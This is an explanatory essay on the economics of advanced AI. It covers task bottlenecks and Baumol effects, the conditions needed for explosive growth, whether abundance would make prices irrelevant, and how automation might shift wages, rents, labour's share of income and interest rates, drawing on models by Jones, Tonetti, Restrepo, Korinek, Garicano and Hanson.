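Despite its name, Baumol's cost disease leaves people able to buy at least as much as before. An hour's work still buys one haircut, or ten lamps where it used to buy one. But if lamps and haircuts are poor substitutes, economic growth slows toward the rate at which barbers become more productive.

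### Weak links

Aghion and colleagues apply Baumol's reasoning to the tasks that go into producing things. In the simplest version of their model, machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest. Capital K is spread evenly over the automated tasks and labour L over the others, so each automated task gets K/β and each remaining task gets L/(1 − β). If σ between tasks is 0.5, output Y is the harmonic average of what the tasks produce:

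1/Y = β²/K + (1 − β)²/L

More capital shrinks only the first term, so output can never exceed L/(1 − β)². If machines do half the tasks, the ceiling is four units of output per worker. It rises to 100 units at 90 percent and 10,000 at 99 percent. A bottleneck is therefore severe while the set of automated tasks stays fixed, but the ceiling quadruples each time the share of tasks left to people halves.

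Better or more plentiful machines lower the share of spending on automated tasks, because what they produce becomes cheap, while automating more tasks raises it. Charles Jones, one of the model's three authors, notes in lecture slides that these effects can balance, so that labour keeps a large share of income even when capital does 99 percent of tasks. At that level of automation, the formula above implies that workers would keep two thirds of income if there were about 20,000 units of effective capital per worker. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase of Jones's quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023).

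The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this idea. They call the hard-to-improve tasks weak links, and begin with an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of total costs, and the output of every other task stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

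| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs now | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid work, taken as the cognitive half | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, and at that value they put the gain from automating cognitive work at 18 percent, slightly below the formula's 19 percent. These gains are small for infinite productivity, partly because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and the 19 percent would become 78 percent. The same difference explains why free computing quadruples the household's consumption, while this formula, with s at one half and σ at 0.5, gives only a doubling. Even a 78 percent gain is less than three years of growth at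 30 percent a year.

Much therefore depends on whether σ is this low. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of earlier estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because the usual estimates also count the substitution of capital for labour that happens when firms automate a task.

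They also report that the share of American business income going to owners of information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's finding that computers' share of spending rose in the decade after 2000, though he measured purchases rather than income. The fall is also much smaller than σ = 0.3 alone would produce. If the relative price of computers fell by 10 percent a year, as Nordhaus assumed, and firms used them for the same tasks throughout, the share should now be below 1 percent. Presumably firms kept finding new tasks for computers, which the weak-link model also allows for.

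That other half accounts for most of past growth in Jones and Tonetti's calculations. Had American businesses stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". With those estimates, the data imply that machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation really went at half the measured pace, that minimum falls to 0.1.

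Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from their preliminary draft of March 2026, which they followed with a working paper in November.

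Even the slow case can eventually lead to fast growth. Its long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth of 1 percent and Φ measures the strength of the whole feedback loop. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95, which gives 19 percent a year, although the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and with a Φ above 1 growth explodes. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to know which of these cases is right.

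### What double-digit growth would require

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas used this reasoning to dispute forecasts from the AI industry. They accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and that nothing in growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent, but they consider double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

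One suggestion is to consider how rich people would become before considering growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This arithmetic is a useful check on careless forecasts, though it doesn't predict how rich people will be.

For double-digit growth, Moll and Imas say, five things must all hold:

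- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on what gets automated.
- Somebody can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology grows explosively as a result.

The second condition involves relative prices. Suppose automated goods initially account for half of all spending, their producers' productivity grows at a continuously compounded rate of 40 percent a year, nothing else improves, and σ is 0.5.

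| Years from the start | Automated goods' share of spending | Growth of real consumption per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 11% |
| 10 | 12% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.7% |

Growth stays in double digits for about five and a half years and then fades, even though productivity growth in the automated sector never slows. Real consumption never exceeds four times its starting level. Moll and Imas say an economy can avoid this outcome only if it has no messy jobs that machines can't do, no goods that people value for a human relationship, no scarce physical inputs, and nothing else that people want but machines can't fully produce.

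Taken literally, that condition is too strong. The economy in the table has many goods that machines can't improve, and it still grows at double-digit rates for several years. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work and none of the rest. The condition is more convincing for growth that lasts. Moll and Imas could still lose their bet to a short burst of growth if automation arrived everywhere at once, but they expect it to arrive gradually.

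### If automation keeps spreading

In the last table, the set of automated goods is fixed. If the set grows, spending on each automated good can shrink without total spending on them falling. This happens in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, where capital's share of income in the baseline version stays at about 37 percent while growth climbs toward 10 percent.

Their model gives a simple rule for how fast automation would have to spread. When capital's share is steady, output per person grows at

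growth in what people can do unaided + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year, growth of 30 percent requires machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti put the recent rate at 1.7 percent for American business and 4 percent for the computer industry. Explosive growth would therefore need automation about ten times as fast as usual, and it would have to stay that fast as the remaining tasks became harder.

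Epoch AI reports much faster growth from partial automation. In its GATE model, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and reaching 30 percent growth requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results are closer to the earlier ones than they seem. By the rule above with σ at 0.5, automating 30 percent of the tasks people do now would roughly double output. That is enough for about four years of 20 percent growth if the automation happens within four years, but growth can't stay at 20 percent afterwards unless AI automates more tasks.

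When a task becomes relatively expensive, people have more reason to automate it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a March 2026 reply to Jones and Tonetti, objects that in their model a single stock of ideas improves every task, whereas in practice inventors would have an intense incentive to work on the bottlenecks. For example, the inventor of a barber robot stands to earn more if a haircut costs as much as ten lamps than if it costs as much as one. The reply also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, to the model. It doesn't build a model with either change, and a high price doesn't guarantee that anyone can automate a task. Childcare, for instance, has been expensive for decades and still hasn't been automated.

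In a model by Farboodi and colleagues, lagging tasks catch up. When tasks are gross complements, firms put more capital into the tasks where data are scarce, so machines learn fastest at the tasks they do worst. The spread of automation then outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises. These results require that machines can learn every task by doing it.

Growth eventually slows if some tasks can never be automated. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which people always do 5 percent of tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class. Infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would raise output 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. In the slower of their two simulations, this economy's growth is indistinguishable from that of a fully automated one for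 the next 75 years. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

### Would abundance make prices irrelevant?

Some people expect abundance to eliminate prices. Elon Musk said on a podcast, "I think money disappears as a concept, honestly" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that if AI and robots can satisfy all human needs, nobody needs money "as a database for labor allocation". Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* that Musk later told *The Economist* that money will no longer play much of a role by 2036.

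If every price in dollars fell by 99 percent, a haircut would still cost as many lamps as before, and people would face the same choices. This makes one version of Musk's argument weak. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, he predicted that output would outgrow the supply of money and cause deflation, until there was no need for currency. But people could give up dollars and still have relative prices. Musk has himself suggested that mass and energy could replace dollars, according to Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant?* (2026). People who traded in mass and energy would still need a relative price to know how much of one to give for the other.

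A better version of the argument assumes that robots can do all work, including building more robots, and that human wants are finite. Musk predicts that robots will eventually "run out of things to do for humans". Everybody would then have so much of everything that one more unit would add nothing. Musk would be right about the consequences, since in price theory a good with no marginal value has a price of zero. Prices would have nothing left to ration, and nobody would have a reason to pay anyone to work.

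For this to happen, though, people must have enough of everything at the same time. Suppose one group still wants a telescope the size of a city. The robots, metal and energy used to make meals could help build it instead, so every meal delays the telescope by a moment. Meals therefore have an opportunity cost again, as does everything else that uses those inputs. That cost may be so small that nobody bothers to charge for a meal, much as cafés give away tap water. Musk could therefore be right about groceries and clothes but wrong about prices in general, because people would still need prices, or some substitute, to decide whether to build the telescope.

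Cheap production doesn't guarantee cheap goods either, because a firm that owned all the robots could charge far more than its costs. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who accepts the 2036 forecast "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that a fifteen-hour working week might then be enough. He thought the needs people feel regardless of what others have would soon be met, but that the desire to feel superior to others might have no limit. Incomes have risen about as much as he expected, but people with full-time jobs still work far more than fifteen hours a week. This shows that a several-fold rise in income is not enough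 to exhaust people's wants, though those wants may still be finite.

### What stays scarce

People don't use unlimited amounts of goods that are already free, because using them takes time. Suppose a two-hour film costs $4 and the viewer values an hour at $20. The full cost of watching it is $44, so making the film free lowers the full cost by only 9 percent, to $40. If the viewer's time later becomes worth $200 an hour, the full cost of watching the free film rises to $400. Rising incomes can therefore raise the full cost of free goods. Companies that give away videos or search results to sell advertising already trade in people's limited attention.

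*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, goes further and argues that the 24-hour day limits how much people can consume. Jay Leno, a television host with a large car collection, can't drive all his cars at once, and the essay treats most of them as closer to savings than consumption. This is a good reason to doubt that people would buy a thousand times as many of the same things. It is a less persuasive reason to expect a limit on total spending, since people can spend more on each hour, through a better holiday or a more effective medical treatment, and can also buy things that take none of their time, such as a telescope on the Moon.

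People can spend any amount of extra income on land without anybody getting more of it. If ten families want the only house on a headland and all their incomes rise tenfold, each can bid ten times as much, and the same family gets the house. The same is true of goods that people want because others can't have them.

*What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) argues that such desires will support a large "relational" sector, where part of what the customer pays for is the person who provides the service. The argument relies on income effects, the changes in what people buy as they get richer. σ leaves these out, so an analyst who knew σ exactly could still be wrong about which way spending will shift. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin and colleagues that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of past shifts between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services, while changes in relative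 prices explain only about a quarter.

In American survey data for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also describes experiments on exclusivity. People would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that the experimenters would prevent some randomly chosen participants from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. In another experiment, making an art print the only copy raised bids by 44 percent when a person had made the work, but by 21 percent when AI was involved.

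These results support the idea that exclusivity is valuable and that AI weakens it, at least for art prints. They are weaker evidence about nurses or teachers, whom Imas also counts as relational workers. Another of Imas's examples is Starbucks, which reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas per store. But its chief executive credited handwritten notes and good seats along with ceramic cups, which machines can make.

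The economist Philip Trammell raised a more serious objection in the comments on the essay. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and he estimates that people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. If spending patterns depended only on income, performers should now receive a large share of all spending, but their share is close to zero. Trammell argues that inventors kept creating new things to buy that didn't need a human performer. What billionaires buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everyone would buy at the same income later, when different products will be available.

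Imas replies that the relational sector includes care, education and hospitality, and claims only that the sector will remain substantial, even if labour's share of all income falls. This disagreement also matters for growth, because if richer people turn to services that only humans can provide, spending moves to the part of the economy that improves slowest, and growth slows. If AI invents new machine-made goods as fast as people tire of the old ones, spending can stay with automated production, as Moll and Imas's second condition requires.

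## Wages, rents and the price of machine labour

However much people choose to spend on human work, employers will compare its price with the price of a machine that does the same job. Under competition, each input tends to earn its marginal product, which depends on how scarce the input is relative to the inputs it works with and how easily something else can replace it.

Suppose a delivery firm has ten vans and ten drivers. An eleventh driver would have no van and add almost nothing. If the firm buys ten more vans instead, drivers become the scarce input, and firms will bid up their pay. But if the new vans drive themselves, buying them doesn't make drivers scarce. More capital can therefore raise wages or lower them.

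### The factor-price frontier

Suppose a crate of goods sells for $100 and takes 4 hours of labour and 8 hours of machine time. Under competition its cost equals its price, so

4 × wage + 8 × machine rental = $100

A wage of $15 and a rental of $5 satisfy this equation, and so do many other pairs. Together they form the factor-price frontier, which shows the highest wage firms can pay at each machine rental. (It is usually a curve, because firms change their mix of inputs as prices change.)

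Now an invention cuts the labour needed from 4 hours to 3. If the rental stays at $5, the wage rises to $20. If the invention raises demand for machines enough to push the rental to $6.50, the wage rises only to $16. At a rental of $8, the wage falls to $12, even though the technology has improved.

Simon used the frontier in 1965 to argue that automation would raise wages. Interest rates had shown no long-run trend, so he expected the return on capital to stay about the same, which left the gains to labour. Korinek and colleagues use a version in percentages:

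labour's share × rise in wages + capital's share × rise in machine rental ≈ rise in productivity

With labour's share at 60 percent, a 3 percent rise in productivity raises wages by 5 percent if the rental rate of capital doesn't change. If the rental rate rises by 7.5 percent, the whole gain goes to capital.

Like Simon, Nordhaus assumes competitive markets and concludes that technical progress raises wages, but he drops Simon's constant capital share. In Nordhaus's model the return on a machine also rises, because each machine does more work every year.

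### Soaring wages and a vanishing share

In Nordhaus's model, wages can rise rapidly while labour's share of income falls to zero, because output rises faster than wages. When σ is constant, a 1 percent rise in output per worker raises the wage by 1/σ percent. His simulation sets σ at 1.25, so the wage rises by 0.8 percent.

Nordhaus also considers workers who are perfect substitutes for machines. No employer will pay them more than it costs to rent machines that do the same work, so their wage falls with the price of machine services. The next table shows the same economy with a small group of such workers, say clerks, added. Labour's share of income starts at 80 percent.

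| Output per worker | Wage of ordinary workers | Labour's share of income | Wage of clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 6.3 times as high | 50% | 1/38 of the starting level |
| 1,000 times as high | 251 times as high | 20% | 1/255 |
| 1 million times as high | 63,000 times as high | 5% | 1/508 |

Ordinary workers and clerks live with the same machines and the same technical progress. Their wages diverge because ordinary workers still do something that machines replace only imperfectly, and each extra machine makes that contribution more valuable. An extra machine only adds to the supply of what clerks do. (The clerks' wage eventually levels off at 1/625 of where it began, when machine services have become as cheap relative to output as they can get.)

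Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe AI as artificial labour, which does the work of labour but accumulates like capital. They find that adding more of it raises labour income if people and machines are poor enough substitutes, and lowers it if they are close enough substitutes.

The effect of more machine labour on wages can depend on a third input that is in fixed supply and always earns a fraction s of income. Wages rise if the elasticity of substitution σ between people and machines is below 1/s, and fall if it is above 1/s. This threshold is 3 if the fixed input is ordinary equipment earning a third of income, and 20 if it is land earning 5 percent. Nordhaus's model has no third input, so s is zero and wages rise at any finite σ.

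Edhan and Hellman add that total labour income can fall because fewer jobs remain, even while average pay in those jobs rises. Wage statistics that cover only people in work would not show this loss.

### The machine's cost as a ceiling

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. If a machine needs 20 units of computing to do an hour of a translator's work, and a unit costs $2, no employer will pay a translator more than $40 an hour. In general,

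highest wage = computing needed to do the work × price of computing

Better algorithms reduce the amount of computing machines need to do a job, and more plentiful chips lower the price of that computing. People who can do several jobs earn the most in the one that machines need the most computing to do, which may not be the one those people spent longest learning.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which output can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts. As computing becomes plentiful, firms automate all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. If we ignore the supplementary part, output becomes

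output = A × (computing + computing that people's work saves)

where A is the output from one more unit of computing, and also its price. Suppose A is $2 and 100 workers each save 20 units an hour, so each earns $40. With 2,000 units of computing, output is $8,000 an hour and labour gets half of it. With 198,000 units, output is $400,000 and labour gets 1 percent. The wage is $40 in both cases. People and machines now add to output separately, so more machines no longer make people more productive. Supplementary work doesn't escape the ceiling, because firms would automate it if its wage rose far enough.

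The ceiling could stay high for some time. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in 2023. Eight billion brains would then have had at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If software is exactly as efficient as the brain, and the stock of computing doubles every ten months, the rate Trammell and Korinek report for Nvidia's chips, machines would take 14 to 19 years from 2023 to catch up. The less efficient the software, the longer they would take.

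Restrepo describes two ways automation could change wages. If engineers know how to automate a task before there is enough computing to do it cheaply, wages change gradually. Total wages rise throughout, although some workers' pay falls for a while. If computing is already plentiful and firms are waiting for the algorithms, wages can change suddenly. For example, a surgeon might earn $300 an hour because no machine can perform surgery. As soon as a machine can do all of a surgeon's work for $30 an hour, the most a surgeon can charge falls to $30, which eliminates the $270 premium for scarce skill.

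The ceiling applies only if buyers accept the machine's version. Restrepo argues that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, for example with an AI therapist that is always available and never tired. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that this is hard to imagine for athletes, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. They also doubt that computing will keep getting cheaper as fast as it has. If its price falls more slowly, firms might keep paying people for decades to do work that machines could technically do.

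### Prices for computing, problems and people

The price of computing depends on how much useful work there is for it. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives separate prices to computing, problems worth solving and human time. He builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which workers attempt problems and pass on the ones they can't solve.

Suppose a solved problem is worth $100. AI solves 80 percent of problems and Ana solves the easier half. Ana and a unit of computing can each attempt one problem a day, and helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting one.

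If computing is scarce, some problems go unattempted and nobody pays for the right to work on one. A unit of computing rents for $80 a day because it could earn that much by itself. Ana attempts a problem and asks the AI for help half the time, which costs an average of $20 per problem. Together they solve 80 percent of problems, which leaves her a wage of $60 after the cost of computing. That is more than the $50 she could earn alone, and it depends on how much computing she saves.

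If computing is so plentiful that some of it stands idle, its rent falls to zero. Owners of computing compete for problems and bid the price of a problem up to $80. Ana can still produce $80 a day with free help from the AI, but she would have to pay $80 for the problem, so she earns nothing. Someone who can solve 90 percent of problems still earns $100 a day by dealing with the AI's failures.

If every problem needs a person at some step, whether for judgement, legal responsibility or a physical act, human time becomes the scarce input, so Ana keeps the whole $80.

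| Situation | Rental of computing | Price of a problem | Ana's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing is scarce | $80 | $0 | $60 |
| Computing is abundant and AI works alone | $0 | $80 | $0 |
| Computing is abundant but each problem needs a person | $0 | $0 | $80 |
| AI works alone and a new problem costs $30 to create | $50 | $30 | $37.50 |

The last row shows what happens when entrepreneurs can create new problems. For Garicano, this means turning a messy need into a job that an AI can do, by specifying it, supplying data and checking the result. If this costs less than the $80 the AI can earn, entrepreneurs create problems until computing is scarce again, and Ana has a wage. If it costs more, they stop and her wage returns to zero. This assumes that a solved problem is worth $100 however many others people solve. If new problems became less valuable as they multiplied, creating them would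 protect Ana's wage less.

Garicano uses radiology as evidence that human involvement matters. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks the next year, yet by September 2025 demand for them and their pay had reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to hospitals still needing a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility. Limits on how many radiologists train each year could also have kept pay high, so this one profession doesn't prove his explanation.

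### Rents on land and energy

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Suppose 1 percent of them set up a zone without AI. With constant returns to scale, they could produce 1 percent of what the workforce produced before AGI. In a competitive economy nobody could gain by moving there, so these workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

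The comparison is with an economy that had no computing. Thompson and colleagues object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not help workers. They cite evidence that wages tend to fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. They also suggest that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop wages from following marginal products.

The zone would also need land, energy and materials. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if these are scarce, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. When an input's supply barely responds to its price, economists call its earnings a rent. Higher rents don't produce more land, so land becomes more valuable as the inputs that use it multiply.

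Suppose land always earns 30 percent of income, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and machines multiply the total supply of labour by 1,000. If technology doesn't change, wages fall to 1,000^(−0.3), or 13 percent, of their old level, and land rents rise 1,000^0.7-fold, or about 126-fold. If land earns only 5 percent of income, wages fall to 71 percent of their old level and rents rise about 700-fold. A worker who owns no land is worse off in both cases.

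Restrepo notes that wages and rents together would still rise, becoming 38 times as high in the example where land earns 30 percent. He adds that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but people own land much less equally than they own labour. He also expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, and better technology could offset the fall in wages. The economy could therefore grow very fast while people who live on wages alone fall behind or even become poorer.

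Scarcity protects wages only when it raises the cost of machine labour more than it hurts people. Suppose an hour of machine work takes $2 of chip rental and 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the hour costs $2.50, far below a human wage of $25. At $5 a kilowatt-hour, the hour costs $27, and hiring the person is cheaper. But electricity at that price would also make heating and many goods more expensive, so the $25 would buy less. The owners of existing power plants would collect large rents until somebody built more plants.

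### A worker and a manufactured good

An AI system that can start companies, learn new skills and operate robots is a kind of labour. It is also a manufactured good, made from chips and machinery and run on electricity. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that familiar rules about labour and about manufactured goods predict different prices for such a system, and that keeping both rules breaks a third one, about growth:

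- Labour keeps its value. The number of skilled workers has grown enormously, and people have kept finding useful things for them to do. By this rule, AI labour stays expensive however many systems there are, and human workers can go on earning good wages.
- Manufactured goods get cheaper as production expands. Higher demand leads firms to build factories and find better methods. By this rule, AI labour becomes very cheap and pulls down the wages of people who compete with it, perhaps below what they need to buy food.
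- The world economy doesn't grow explosively.

Suppose the rules about labour and manufactured goods both hold, and an AI system costs $25,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. The owner can use each system's earnings to build two more every year, so one system becomes 243 after five years. If AI labour keeps its value as the systems multiply, the economy grows explosively.

Anyone who rejects explosive growth has to reject either the assumption that AI labour keeps its value as it becomes plentiful or the assumption that AI systems become cheap. Either could fail in ordinary price theory, the first because bottlenecks elsewhere in production hold back output, and the second because chips or electricity remain scarce.

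These rules are rules of thumb drawn from history, not part of price theory, so the trilemma doesn't refute the theory. Nobody has been able to manufacture skilled workers, so their supply grew slowly while capital and ideas accumulated alongside them. Buyers of most manufactured goods eventually have enough, so production catches up with demand. The supply of AI labour could expand like that of manufactured goods, while demand for it keeps growing as AI systems find new things to do.

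Price theory predicts that the price of AI work at any moment balances the amount people want to buy against the amount existing systems can do. The price rises if demand grows faster than firms can add systems, and falls if supply grows faster. To predict which will happen, an analyst needs to know how quickly firms can build chip factories and power plants, and how quickly they find uses for AI. The theory does not supply these rates, which limits its use in forecasting but does not make it contradictory.

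In the theory, the price of a year's AI work is also separate from the price of the system that does it. In the example, the work costs $50,000 a year and the system costs $25,000, so investors earn a return of 200 percent a year. A return that high usually attracts so much investment that it soon disappears. During explosive growth it lasts, because firms can put new systems to valuable work as fast as they can build them.

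Whether wages are high also depends on the unit used to measure them. An hour of human work might buy less computing every year and still buy more food. In slides on monetary policy under AGI, Korinek describes machine goods that keep getting cheaper while inputs such as the human touch become the bottleneck. People who sell that human touch could buy far more goods than they can today, even if machine owners' incomes grew much faster.

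### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the factor-price frontier to estimate how AI might affect American wages by 2030. In their September 2026 model, either labour or capital can do each task, and competitive firms use whichever is cheaper. Tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers, and people who lose those jobs must search for work elsewhere.

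Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new human tasks appear. Korinek and colleagues use the scenarios to compare assumptions and attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
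| Productivity on those tasks | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI work that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Growth of output per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
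| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by a quarter while output rises by about a third. Total labour income is therefore almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive the whole gain, which raises their income by 81 percent. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less. Other workers together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, because demand for their work rises with output and AI can't do it. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore the cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off.

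The average wage depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. Under that assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 10 percent above its level without AI. If supply increases by only 1 percent, the wage ends up 9 percent below that level. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged rental price, as in Simon's argument, it ends up 30 percent above. As in the crate example, a large enough rise in the rental price of machines turns a gain for workers into a loss.

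Wages may also be slow to respond, in which case an analyst who looked only at wages could miss the harm to workers. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42 percent below their level without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they adjusted very slowly, they would end up 3 percent above that level, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

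Growth of 15 percent is half the threshold for explosive growth, and the model does not show that it would last. It comes from AI spreading rapidly through existing tasks. Faster research contributes little by 2030, when the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could raise growth further but would remove much of the protection the table shows for manual workers.

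It also leaves out the effect of fast growth on people's willingness to save. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so they may demand a higher return. Korinek and colleagues say this could raise the return on capital substantially, which would leave less of the gain for wages.

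## Interest rates and asset prices when incomes soar

The real interest rate is the relative price of goods now and goods later. At a rate of 3 percent, a person who gives up 100 loaves today can have 103 next year. When people expect to be much richer, this rate must rise to keep them saving, and a simple rule shows by how much.

### The saving rule

Take somebody deciding whether to save one more dollar. She may simply prefer to have things sooner, and economists write this impatience as ρ, a percentage per year. She may also expect to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will buy something she needs less. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If her consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more dollar falls by θ percent. When consumption grows at a rate g, an extra dollar therefore loses θ × g percent of its value each year, on top of the loss from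 impatience. Saving is worthwhile only if the interest rate r makes up for both:

r = ρ + θg

At a higher rate she would save more, consuming less now and more later, so g would rise until the two sides were equal again. The table assumes that ρ is 1 percent. The bond pays $100 in ten years and nothing before then.

| θ | Interest rate if growth is 2% | Interest rate if growth is 30% | Price of the bond at 2% growth | Price of the bond at 30% growth |
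|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% | $82 | $23 |
| 1 | 3% | 31% | $74 | $7 |
| 2 | 5% | 61% | $61 | $0.90 |

(The rule is exact only for rates that compound continuously. With annual rates, the 61 percent would be 71.)

θ is also the inverse of an elasticity of substitution, the one between consumption now and consumption later. If θ is above 1, σ between the two dates is below 1, and they are gross complements. Future consumption then behaves like computing in the household that spent 3 percent of its budget on it.

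### Supply and demand for investment

The saving rule gives the return people demand at each growth rate, but whether they get it depends on what investments can earn. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, models the two as supply and demand for investment capital. Technology determines which projects are possible, and investors undertake the best ones first, stopping when the next project would earn less than the return they demand.

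Hanson sets ρ at 3 percent and θ at 1. He also allows for benefits that investors don't receive, as when a rival copies a new process. If investors get half the benefit of a project, the market return is half the total return. Total growth, including population growth, equals the total return times the fraction of capital that people use to make more capital. This fraction is larger than an ordinary savings rate because Hanson counts skills as capital. With population growing by 1.4 percent a year, as it was in 1995, his equations give:

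| Fraction of capital used to make more capital | Total return on the worst project undertaken | Market return | Growth of consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 42% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| 46% | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| 48% | 80% | 40% | 37% |

At the top of the table, better technology mostly leads people to invest more, and the market return hardly changes. Near the bottom, the fraction invested approaches a limit of 50 percent, and better technology shows up almost entirely as higher returns and faster growth. Hanson calls these the slow and fast modes of growth.

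The economy reaches the fast mode only if technology improves the worst project that anybody still undertakes. A few brilliant projects are not enough because, in Hanson's account, investors race for them. For example, a machine might return 5 percent if a firm built it this year and 40 percent if everybody waited ten years. No firm will wait, since a rival might build it first, so somebody builds it as soon as it returns the market rate. The race uses up the extra return, and society loses the gain from waiting.

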